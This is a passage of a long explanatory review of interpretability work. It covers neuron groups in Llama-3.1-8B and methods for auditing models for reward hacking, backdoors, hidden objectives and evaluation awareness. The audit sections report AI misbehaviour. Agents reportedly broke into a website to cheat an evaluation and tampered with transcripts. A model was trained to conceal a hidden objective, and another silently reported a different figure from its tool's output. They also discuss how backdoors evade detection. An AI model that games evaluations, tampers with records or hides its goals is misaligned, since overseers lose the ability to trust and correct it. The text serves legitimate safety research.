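| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model was certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability fell to about 50%, and 0.2 means it fell to about 82%. The researchers say a group explains a prompt only if it passes all three tests with the same set of layers.

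These demanding tests exclude some groups an auditor would want to know about. If two separate groups could each produce the same behaviour alone, removing either one would change little, so neither would count as necessary. The tests would then miss both groups, even if the behaviour were dangerous.

The tests are generous in one respect, because a group needs to pass in only some of its layers. If a group occupies six layers, listing them in order gives 21 unbroken runs, and the researchers try all of them on each prompt. With so many attempts, some groups will pass by luck, so the results need to be compared with those of random groups.

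### Six neurons that follow "an"

The group behind vowel-initial words passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with the article "an". This shows that the group is specific to "an", but it doesn't show that the group matters whenever "an" occurs. To test that, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them, and studied the group's six members in layers 2 to 14.

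Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, the same as if every word the model expected became about 150 times less likely. For example, the top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" changed from "essential" to "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an". Removing six random neurons left most predictions almost unchanged.

The researchers then kept the six neurons and four always-on neurons and removed the rest of the 86,016 in those layers. The median divergence was 0.053. It rose to 3.15 when they removed the six too, so the always-on neurons cannot explain the low divergence. Oddly, removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in their layers. Without the six, the other neurons seem to push the prediction further from the original than having no MLP output would.

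On a few prompts, removing the group made hardly any difference. After "to give you an", the model can predict "example" from the familiar phrase, without a rule about vowels.

*We found an neuron in GPT-2*, an earlier paper, describes a single neuron in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large that promotes the word "an" itself. When the experimenters replaced "apple" with "lemon" in a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, the model switched from "an" to "a". Restoring the neuron's original activation recovered 50% of the difference between the two articles' scores, and restoring the whole layer recovered 49%. GPT-2 has to anticipate a vowel to choose "an", whereas the Llama group only has to respond to an article that is already there. Agreement between an article and its noun can therefore involve separate mechanisms at neighbouring tokens, and a search at one token will find only the mechanism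 that operates there.

### Redundant voting

Shilov and colleagues also tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They held every other MLP neuron in the six layers at zero, except the always-on ones. Removing any one of the six had little effect, even the layer 14 neuron, which was the most effective by itself. The researchers call this redundant voting because the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

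A simple sum of the neurons' effects can produce the same pattern. Assume that the intact model is almost certain to choose a vowel-initial word, and that removing neurons changes only the balance between vowel-initial words and the rest. If L is the log-odds of a vowel-initial word, the probability of such a word is 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ), and the KL divergence is about ln(1 + e⁻ᴸ). Suppose L is −4.5 without the group, the neuron in layer 14 adds 4.5, those in layers 5 and 12 add 3 each, and the other three add 2 in total.

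| Members kept | Measured mean KL | KL from the simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 | 2.58 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.51 |

The weights in this sum are chosen to fit, so the match does not prove that the neurons' effects add up this way. But the measurements are evidence against a rule that requires a minimum number of active neurons, because the two neurons in layers 5 and 14 preserve the prediction far better than the other four members together.

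If all six neurons push in the same direction, that direction may be a simpler description than the group. Shilov and colleagues expect that some of their groups repeatedly reinforce one or two directions across layers, while others carry out successive steps of a computation. Comparing the neurons' output vectors could help distinguish these cases, since Shone and Dunlap found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers.

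### A copying group that depends on one neuron

Another group helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as a file called Delta.exe, the model was almost certain to write "Delta" again after "should check the". When the researchers removed seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, it predicted "location" instead.

This group is much less redundant. In the same kind of subset test, removing neuron 6,134 in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of a token, a divergence of 7.37 would mean that the token's probability fell to about 1 in 1,600.

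The seven neurons cannot do the copying alone, because attention must first bring the filename to the end of the prompt. Attention heads called induction heads are known to copy text this way, but Shilov and colleagues did not test whether the seven neurons work with them. The sufficiency test could not have revealed that the neurons depend on attention, because it leaves attention running throughout.

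### What 10.3% coverage means

The groups passed all three tests on about one held-out prompt in ten. Coverage falls as the requirements become stricter:

| Largest group allowed | Layers explained by one group | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
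| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

On a prompt in the top row, a group accounts for what the MLP neurons of at least one layer contribute to one token. It explains none of the attention blocks and none of the MLP neurons in the remaining layers. Even a group that covers 12 layers leaves out 20 of the model's 32. The figures therefore do not mean that the researchers understand 10.3% of what Llama does.

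Coverage also depends on how often the MLP layers affect the prediction. A prompt fails the layer test, and so cannot count as explained, if removing all the MLP neurons from a group's layers would hardly change the prediction. Some of the unexplained 90% of prompts may fail this test, while others may involve groups that the search missed or computations spread over too many neurons.

As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues took groups that had explained at least one prompt and shuffled their neurons within each layer, keeping each group's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained 2.91% of the test prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real groups. A shuffled group presumably explains a prompt when one of its neurons has a strong enough effect regardless of the others. About 30% of the real groups' coverage may therefore not depend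 on their particular combination of neurons. The rest is good evidence that the combinations matter.

The same experiment compared ways of choosing the top five neurons. Ranking neurons by the derivative alone gave 6.31% coverage. Ranking them by how strongly they activated gave 2.5 to 2.7%, slightly worse than the shuffled groups. Strong activity is apparently a poor guide to which neurons determine a prediction. An auditor of a language model can compute the derivative instead, whereas neuroscientists have to define brain ensembles by activity because they cannot compute such a derivative in a brain.

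### Mostly phrases, suppressed words, formatting and grammar

To see what the groups do, the researchers gave a language model up to 100 prompts for each of 5,281 groups, along with Llama's predictions before and after the group's removal. The groups all came from the division with γ = 256, and each had explained at least ten prompts. The language model assigned each group to one of eight classes:

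| What the groups do | Share of prompts explained | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Complete common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppress particular tokens | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Handle formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Apply grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Finish split words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Promote a topic's vocabulary | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieve or compute | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Groups for phrases, token suppression, formatting and grammar together account for about 86% of the prompts explained. The few grammar groups cover many prompts because agreement rules apply in all kinds of text. A typical phrase group promotes "each" at the start of "each other", but not in other contexts. One suppression group consists of two neurons in layer 29 that suppress "fraction" and "fractions". Removing these neurons raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from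 21% to 74%.

Only 3.7% of the groups, about 195, are involved in retrieval or computation. One of them, a group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, supports multiplication. When the researchers removed it, the model completed "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. The group also contributes to converting kilometres to miles, which a search limited to written multiplication problems would not have revealed.

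Shilov and colleagues speculate that training dedicates small groups of neurons to frequent computations that need exact answers, such as closing a bracket, so that other functions interfere with them less. This may partly explain the distribution, but frequent behaviours are also easier for the method to find. The labels are less reliable than the coverage figures, and the researchers warn that some of them may be wrong or too broad.

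### Behaviours that the search can miss

Shilov and colleagues describe no groups that are obviously relevant to safety. They did not look for deception, refusal or hidden goals, and these behaviours had little chance to appear in the text they used, which was mainly web pages, encyclopaedia articles and mathematics, with no large sample of assistant conversations. The search was also sensitive to the data used to build the graph, so different text could produce different groups.

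The necessity test also favours behaviours that decide a single word. Consider a group that raises the probability of a misleading word from 10% to 30%, at the expense of all other words equally. Removing the group would give a KL divergence of

0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.15,

well below the required 0.7. Such a group could make a long answer much more misleading through many small changes, yet it would fail the test at every token. An auditor could lower the cut-off, or measure the effect over a whole answer, but would have to expect more false positives or more computation.

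Restricting the search to the last token hides mechanisms that involve several positions. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they occur, and others may combine them at the equals sign. The method can connect only the neurons active at the equals sign. In an audit, the neurons that detect a suspicious instruction may be active hundreds of tokens before the response, so the search could miss them and find only the neurons that produce the response.

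Each run of the Leiden algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one group. The weekday neurons in GPT-2 Large don't fit this rule, because a shared core helps promote all seven days while other neurons are exclusive to one day. The algorithm would have to put the core in one day's group, make it a separate group, or merge all the days into one group. Pooling the six divisions allows some overlap, but a neuron can belong to at most six groups.

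### Grouping prompts or splitting the weights

Some other methods group the prompts before looking for a mechanism. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) clusters passages by a small model's activations and derivatives, then finds a circuit of SAE features for each cluster, which produced thousands of circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clusters prompts by which connections in the model matter for them. Its test mixtures had only about 1,000 prompts each, drawn from known tasks such as arithmetic.

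This approach lets a neuron or feature take part in any number of circuits, which avoids the problem with the weekday core. The drawback is that each prompt normally belongs to one cluster, even if the model does several things at once. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve both problems together by sorting all of a model's neurons into modules while also finding the topics that go with each module.

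None of these choices addresses a weakness in the sufficiency test, which removes all the neurons outside the group at once. One of those neurons might raise a word's score by 5 points while another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so the group passes, but removing only one could change the prediction. An auditor who relied on the test would wrongly conclude that the two neurons had no influence.

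In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use a stricter standard. They split a model's weight matrices into simple parts and require that any parts not needed for a given input be removable in any combination, wholly or partly. During training, an adversarial procedure searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Two parts that merely cancel each other out would fail this requirement.

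The method also covers attention, where Bushnaq and colleagues found parts that have specific roles and typically span several attention heads. They have applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The method also has to learn its units, whereas the groups that Shilov and colleagues found consist of neurons already in the model.

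## Audits for harmful text, hidden behaviours and concealed goals

The search of Llama-3.1-8B found no neuron groups that were obviously relevant to safety. Most safety work on models' internals has used directions, but Shone and Dunlap tried single neurons on several of the same tasks in the second part of their November 2026 study. How well any unit works depends heavily on what the auditor knows at the start.

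### Detecting behaviour that the auditor can describe

An AI agent reward hacks when it earns the reward for a task without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks for agents. Reading what agents write does not reliably catch reward hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and some tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

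Goodfire's researchers looked for a sign of reward hacking in the activations instead. They made simple code examples, some with a hack and some without, and computed the difference-in-means direction, u, between the two groups. To see what u responds to, they searched internet text for the passages that scored highest on it. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on a speed test. Another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding the information it would need later. Neither passage looks like the code examples, so the direction picks up something broader than a style of programming.

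Both passages are about cheating, however, so an agent that warns its user about a flawed benchmark might score as highly as one that exploits it. A good test set would include both kinds of agent. Goodfire reports that its probes detect hacks that a language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. Its description of reward hacking also covers agents that recognise an evaluation or reason about hidden tests, so the high rates may include cases in which the agent did not steal an answer.

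Detection is easier when the behaviour is common. As with the descriptions of Qwen neurons, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. A probe could therefore be very useful for detecting frequent reward hacking but, at the same accuracy, nearly useless for detecting a behaviour that a model shows only occasionally.

Shone and Dunlap built detectors for harmful text without labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons from three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automated description of those passages, and the words that the J-lens gives for the neuron's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

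That ranking is about what one would expect. A neuron has an advantage over keywords because it can respond to a threat that contains none of the obvious words. A trained classifier can combine many activations and learn from labels where harmful text begins, whereas a neuron's weights come from training on next-token prediction, which doesn't teach it to separate harmful from harmless text where a safety policy would. Neurons look most useful for new kinds of harm that have no labelled examples yet.

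The choice of neuron needs some care, because two neurons that fire on the same harmful request can do opposite things. One might promote words of refusal, and the other words that continue the request. Either would work for detecting harmful requests, but an auditor who wanted to change the model's behaviour would have to know which was which, and could not learn this from the passages that activate them.

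### Steering with a neuron and with a published probe

An auditor can also steer a model with a neuron's output vector v by adding it to the residual stream, whether or not the neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Using v saves the work of training a vector, and the auditor knows that the model itself writes v to the stream. Successful steering doesn't show that the neuron causes the behaviour in normal use, since steering ignores the conditions under which the neuron fires.

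Directions that detect a behaviour can be bad at controlling it. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions in an earlier Anthropic post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

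A direction built from the trigger worked better. To see how this could happen, suppose the trigger changes two numbers in a layer from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the bad behaviour depends only on the second. A probe that reads only the first number detects the trigger perfectly, but subtracting the probe's direction doesn't change the behaviour. The difference in means between inputs with and without the trigger is (1, 1). Subtracting it from a triggered input gives (0, 0), which switches the behaviour off. On ordinary text, the same subtraction gives (−1, −1), which the model has never encountered, so it may do damage there.

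A user worried about a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, so in practice they can't use the better direction. Backdoors are a realistic worry for the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. The word means that somebody has removed the direction behind refusals so that the model will comply with almost any request. The uploaders are mostly individuals, any of whom could have added a backdoor at the same time. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

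Some behaviours have a direction that controls them, as abliteration shows for refusal. A backdoor may not have one, so an auditor has to test each behaviour separately, with random directions as a baseline.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how an auditor who knows a backdoor's action can find what triggers it. For example, an auditor might ask when a model would turn against its developers. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and excluded arbitrary strings. Their methods learn steering vectors that make the model perform the action, then interpret each vector by its similarity to SAE entries. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. There may be many ways to push a model into an action, and only one need resemble the trigger.

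### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used learned directions to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The paper compared the activity of these directions, the entries of an SAE, before and after such training. An entry for a "toxic persona" stood out, and steering with it could increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour.

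An SAE describes the model before and after fine-tuning with the same set of features, which makes the comparison easy to interpret. But if fine-tuning creates a direction that the SAE's dictionary lacks, the change shows up as unlabelled reconstruction error.

Neurons provide a vocabulary with no such gap, at least for the MLP blocks. If fine-tuning changes a neuron's activation on some token from a to a′ and its output vector from v to v′, the change in what it adds to the residual stream is

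a′v′ − av = (a′ − a)v + a′(v′ − v).

The first term measures the change in when and how strongly the neuron fires, and the second measures the change in what it writes. If fine-tuning reuses existing functions, as Shone and Dunlap conclude, the second term should be small, and labels from the base model still apply. For example, if a neuron's activation on a prompt rises from 0.2 to 4 while v barely changes, the auditor already knows what the extra 3.8v promotes and only has to explain why the neuron now fires more strongly there.

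Shone and Dunlap studied three kinds of model organism, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Some had backdoors, some had emergent misalignment, and some had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, such as a love of cats from lists of numbers. Shone and Dunlap looked for the neurons behind the trained behaviour and built auditing methods that find the behaviour from the weights. They report that neurons help an auditor find such hidden behaviours.

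Working from the weights matters most for backdoors, because the auditor doesn't have to find the trigger first. Subliminal learning is an equally good test, because someone who searched the training data would see only numbers and would probably miss the flaw, while comparing neurons might reveal it.

Shone and Dunlap also examined public models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helps to show how. Such a model can pass a test of its answers while the information is still in its weights.

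The comparison has limits. An outside examiner may not have the base model, and the comparison will not show a flaw that the base model already had. Changes in the attention blocks affect neurons only indirectly. Narrow fine-tuning may also leave unusually clear traces, because every training example pushes the model the same way. A flaw that arises in ordinary training, from millions of varied examples, could be much harder to see.

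### Searching for an objective of unknown content

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up an auditing game around a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, regardless of what users wanted.

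Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of SAEs, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the SAEs and how much from the data.

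Later experiments with AI agents as auditors suggest that success depended heavily on the SAE's training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, and failed when the SAE's training text left out the invented documents. The SAE may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text, and in a real audit nobody knows which documents to include in its training data.

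### Translating whole activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not divide the activations into parts at all. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes the entire residual-stream vector at one layer and one token and produces a few short paragraphs about it. The NLA consists of two copies of the model under audit. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of

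‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that lead to the smallest reconstruction error. The trained NLAs accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers guard against this by first training both on summaries written by another Claude model. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French would have destroyed a code hidden in the wording, but these changes made reconstruction only slightly worse.

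Some of the descriptions contain false details. For a text on Korean history, one description included a source that does not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read for repeated themes and check anything important by another method.

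One such check concerned a puzzling answer in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested the hypothesis that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive. The researchers then looked for causal evidence by tracing how SAE entries, which are learned directions, affected the answer. An entry for "ends with 91" was active from the original problem onwards and outweighed an entry for the tool's 492.

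An NLA can also produce a direction, without labelled examples. The researchers edited a description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two vectors for steering. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", though only about half the attempts succeeded and some of the verses were odd.

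### How the NLA did in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the hidden-objective model to AI agents again, with an NLA and an SAE trained only on generic text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that had the NLA but no access to the training data found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without the NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

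In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects this behaviour to the other odd ones. An auditor with a list of separate features can therefore see every odd behaviour and still miss their common cause. However, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

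Both halves of the NLA started as copies of the model under audit, so their weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. A description that mentions reward-model biases might therefore come from the activation or from knowledge in the verbaliser's own weights, triggered by the chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge that the model had. Either source can give an auditor a lead, but a claim about what the model was computing at that token depends on which source produced the description. An auditor could test this by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

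The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms for reward-model bias. Another, trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model, produced terms for particular biases but not for the concept that unites them. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to use, but an auditor with a new model would not know which to choose.

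### Signs of an unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and discovers a secret it could use to blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in a transcript that never mentions a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

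To measure this at scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens at random from each response and counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic found such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether the model does destructive things while coding, though the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

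The any-of-50 rule makes these percentages sensitive to rare mistakes. If each description independently has a chance q of triggering the grader wrongly, the chance of flagging a transcript is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰.

With q at one in a thousand, that is already 5%. The control transcripts are somewhat reassuring. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. If the grader had wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, it would have flagged 78% of the sessions. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate of flagged sessions could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

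No one can directly observe whether a model is treating a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when it should. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the model towards or away from a "this is a test" direction, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The measure changed as predicted in all three cases. The steering result is the weakest evidence, because the researchers had added the direction to the same activations that the NLA then described. The rewritten prompts are better evidence. Across 11 evaluations, measured awareness was never higher on the realistic versions than on the originals, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

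On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model stated openly. The fifty tokens sampled were a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and the NLA often found no sign of awareness even in tokens next to an open statement of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the figures to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model suspects a test.

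Anthropic has since used a different score in its audits. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it 6 or more out of 10 if the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The obvious way to measure this would be to suppress the awareness and run the same tests again. Until someone reports that effect, readers cannot tell whether the 43% should cast doubt on all of the safety results or only a few.

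### Few audits have used groups of neurons

Few studies locate a safety-relevant behaviour in a specific group of neurons and then test the group by ablation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the groups with the most careful causal tests do addition or choose a word after "an". Shone and Dunlap's work on model organisms comes closest to such a study of safety-relevant behaviour, since they traced trained behaviours to the neurons responsible. But neurons that changed together during fine-tuning are only a candidate group until someone shows they are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

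An auditor could combine existing tools to find such a group, starting with Goodfire's direction u, which accompanies reward hacking. The auditor could collect the neurons that add the most along u and remove them together while an agent works on a task it tends to cheat on, to test whether the cheating depends on them. Removing them one at a time could miss the effect, because they may be redundant, as the neurons for "an" were.

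A test like this needs many runs. Suppose removing the group reduces an agent's cheating from half of its attempts to a quarter. An experimenter needs about 55 attempts with the group and 55 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent cheats only once in a thousand attempts and removing the group halves that rate, the experimenter needs about 47,000 of each. Ablation is therefore practical for common misbehaviour, or for a backdoor whose trigger is known, but it requires a very large number of runs for anything rare.

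The unlearning study found that a model can stop giving certain answers without losing the knowledge behind them, and ablation could have the same outcome. If removing 30 neurons ends a behaviour, the behaviour depends on at least some of them. But other neurons may still encode the goal that the behaviour served, and further training could connect that goal to the output again.

### Labels, training and prior suspicion

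| What the auditor tracks | Labelled examples | Extra training | What the auditor must know or suspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | None | None | A concept to search for, or a base model to compare with |
| A neuron group found by attribution | Sometimes matched pairs of prompts | None | A prompt that produces the behaviour |
| A probe or difference-in-means direction | Yes, though synthetic ones may do | Very little | The behaviour itself |
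| SAE entries | None | One dictionary per layer | Little, but the training text must cover the concept |
| Whole activations, through an NLA | None | Two copies of the model | Little, apart from which layer and tokens to read |

The entry for single neurons makes them look slightly better than they are, because a language model must describe each of the hundreds of thousands of neurons before an auditor can choose among them. The auditor can reuse these descriptions in every later search, though, while each new probe needs its own examples.

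An NLA takes a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage of training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. A probe needs only one dot product per token, which is why Goodfire can propose running its probes throughout training.

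Given these differences, an auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular behaviour could first run an NLA on a few well-chosen transcripts, then build a probe for whatever behaviour its descriptions might indicate and run the probe on everything else. To explain or repair the behaviour, the auditor would still have to trace it to particular neurons and attention heads, because an NLA cannot show which part of an activation led to a description.

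### What a negative result is worth

Suppose an auditor starts with a probability p that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that finds such an objective with probability s and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If p is 50% and s is 13%, roughly the success rate of agents with an NLA, one failed audit lowers the probability only to 47%. If s is 3%, it lowers it to 49%. Ten independent failures at 13% would lower it to 20%, but ten runs with the same NLA at the same layer are not independent, because all ten will fail if that layer does not carry the information.

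The value of s differs between units. When a probe does not fire, that is evidence about the kind of behaviour in its training examples, but almost none about other kinds. An SAE may have no feature for the concept. A search of neuron descriptions can miss a neuron's rare second function, and removing one neuron at a time can miss a whole group. An NLA may miss information that the model cannot express in words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that Claude can describe the patterns that the J-lens finds more readily than the rest of its processing.

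Backdoors are hard to audit for with any of the three units. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that includes one backdoor built to evade detection. Some techniques detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report a practical scanner that relies on none of the three units. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, which memory-extraction techniques can leak. The scanner exploits this and looks for distinctive patterns in the attention heads and the output when a trigger is present. An audit confined to MLP neurons would not examine the attention patterns.

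Developers can estimate s by planting the kinds of flaws they fear and counting how many the auditors find. The estimate will probably be too high if narrow fine-tuning makes planted flaws easier to see than natural ones. Auditing also has a theoretical limit for some simple networks. The forum post *what progress have we made on automated auditing* cites a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that a backdoor can be impossible to detect even with full access to the weights. The proof covers random feature regression and wide ReLU networks with one layer, so it does not settle whether the same limit applies to transformers.

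Detecting a backdoor when it activates is easier than finding it in advance. According to the same post, simple methods can usually detect whether a particular input has triggered a backdoor, for instance by measuring how much the model's activations differ from those on ordinary inputs. Such a monitor works without the trigger or a label for the behaviour, so a developer can run it on a model whose audit found nothing.

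## Whether neuron groups in transformers behave like brain ensembles

Like the cells of a brain ensemble, the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B's groups repeatedly work together. The groups may also be capable of pattern completion, in which a few members switch on the whole group. If so, an auditor could monitor only those few members, and someone planting a backdoor would need to affect only them.

### Which neurons can influence each other

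Cells in the cortex form loops, so activity can return to the cells that started it. In *ELiSe* (2024), loops let a simulated recurrent network complete a sequence it had learned. The experimenters reset all activity to zero, waited 125 milliseconds and briefly nudged some of the units with a short piece of the sequence, and the network then replayed all of it.

A transformer has no loops within a single pass. An MLP neuron's activation depends on the vector that enters the MLP block and on the neuron's own weights, but not on any other neuron in the layer. Stimulating 27 of the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 would therefore leave the last one unchanged at that token, so the architecture alone rules out pattern completion in that group.

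Completion is possible in a group that extends over several layers, because an earlier neuron i adds aᵢvᵢ to the residual stream and a later neuron j reads the stream with its weights kⱼ. Raising aᵢ by δ changes the later neuron's reading by

δ(kⱼ · vᵢ),

ignoring normalisation and whatever the layers in between do with the change. A gated neuron has two such readings. The six neurons for "an" are in six different layers, so they form 30 ordered pairs, and influence can run in 15 of them. Stimulating the neuron in layer 2 could activate all the others, but stimulating the one in layer 14 could activate none of them.

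Influence can also reach later tokens. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains that it crosses between token positions only through attention, and only forwards. Attention can carry the output of layer 14 to a later token, but only into layer 15 and above. Influence gets back to the earlier layers only when the model chooses a token and processes it as new input, and this loop can carry only the information in that choice.

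### Attention as associative memory

A Hopfield network is a classic model of memory that stores patterns and restores a whole one from a damaged copy. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, show that one update of a modern version is the same calculation as attention. If the columns of X are the stored patterns and ξ is the cue, the update is

ξ′ = X softmax(βXᵀξ).

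The softmax function turns the similarities between the cue and the patterns into positive weights that add up to 1. A larger β gives the best match a larger share of the weight. In a transformer, the stored patterns are "keys" computed from the tokens in the text, and the cue is a "query" computed from the current token.

Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1), and the cue is (1, 1, 0, 0). Its similarities to the two patterns are 2 and 0. With β = 2, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the result is (1, 0.96, 0.96, 0.96), so one step almost completes the first pattern. With β = ½, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the result is (1, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46), a blend of the two. Transformers set β to 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, which here would be ½. Training can still put more of the weight on the closest pattern by increasing the magnitude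 of the keys and queries.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one step is enough to retrieve a pattern that is well separated from the others. When patterns are similar, the network averages them. In the transformers the team examined, attention heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all the patterns, and heads in higher layers averaged over a subset.

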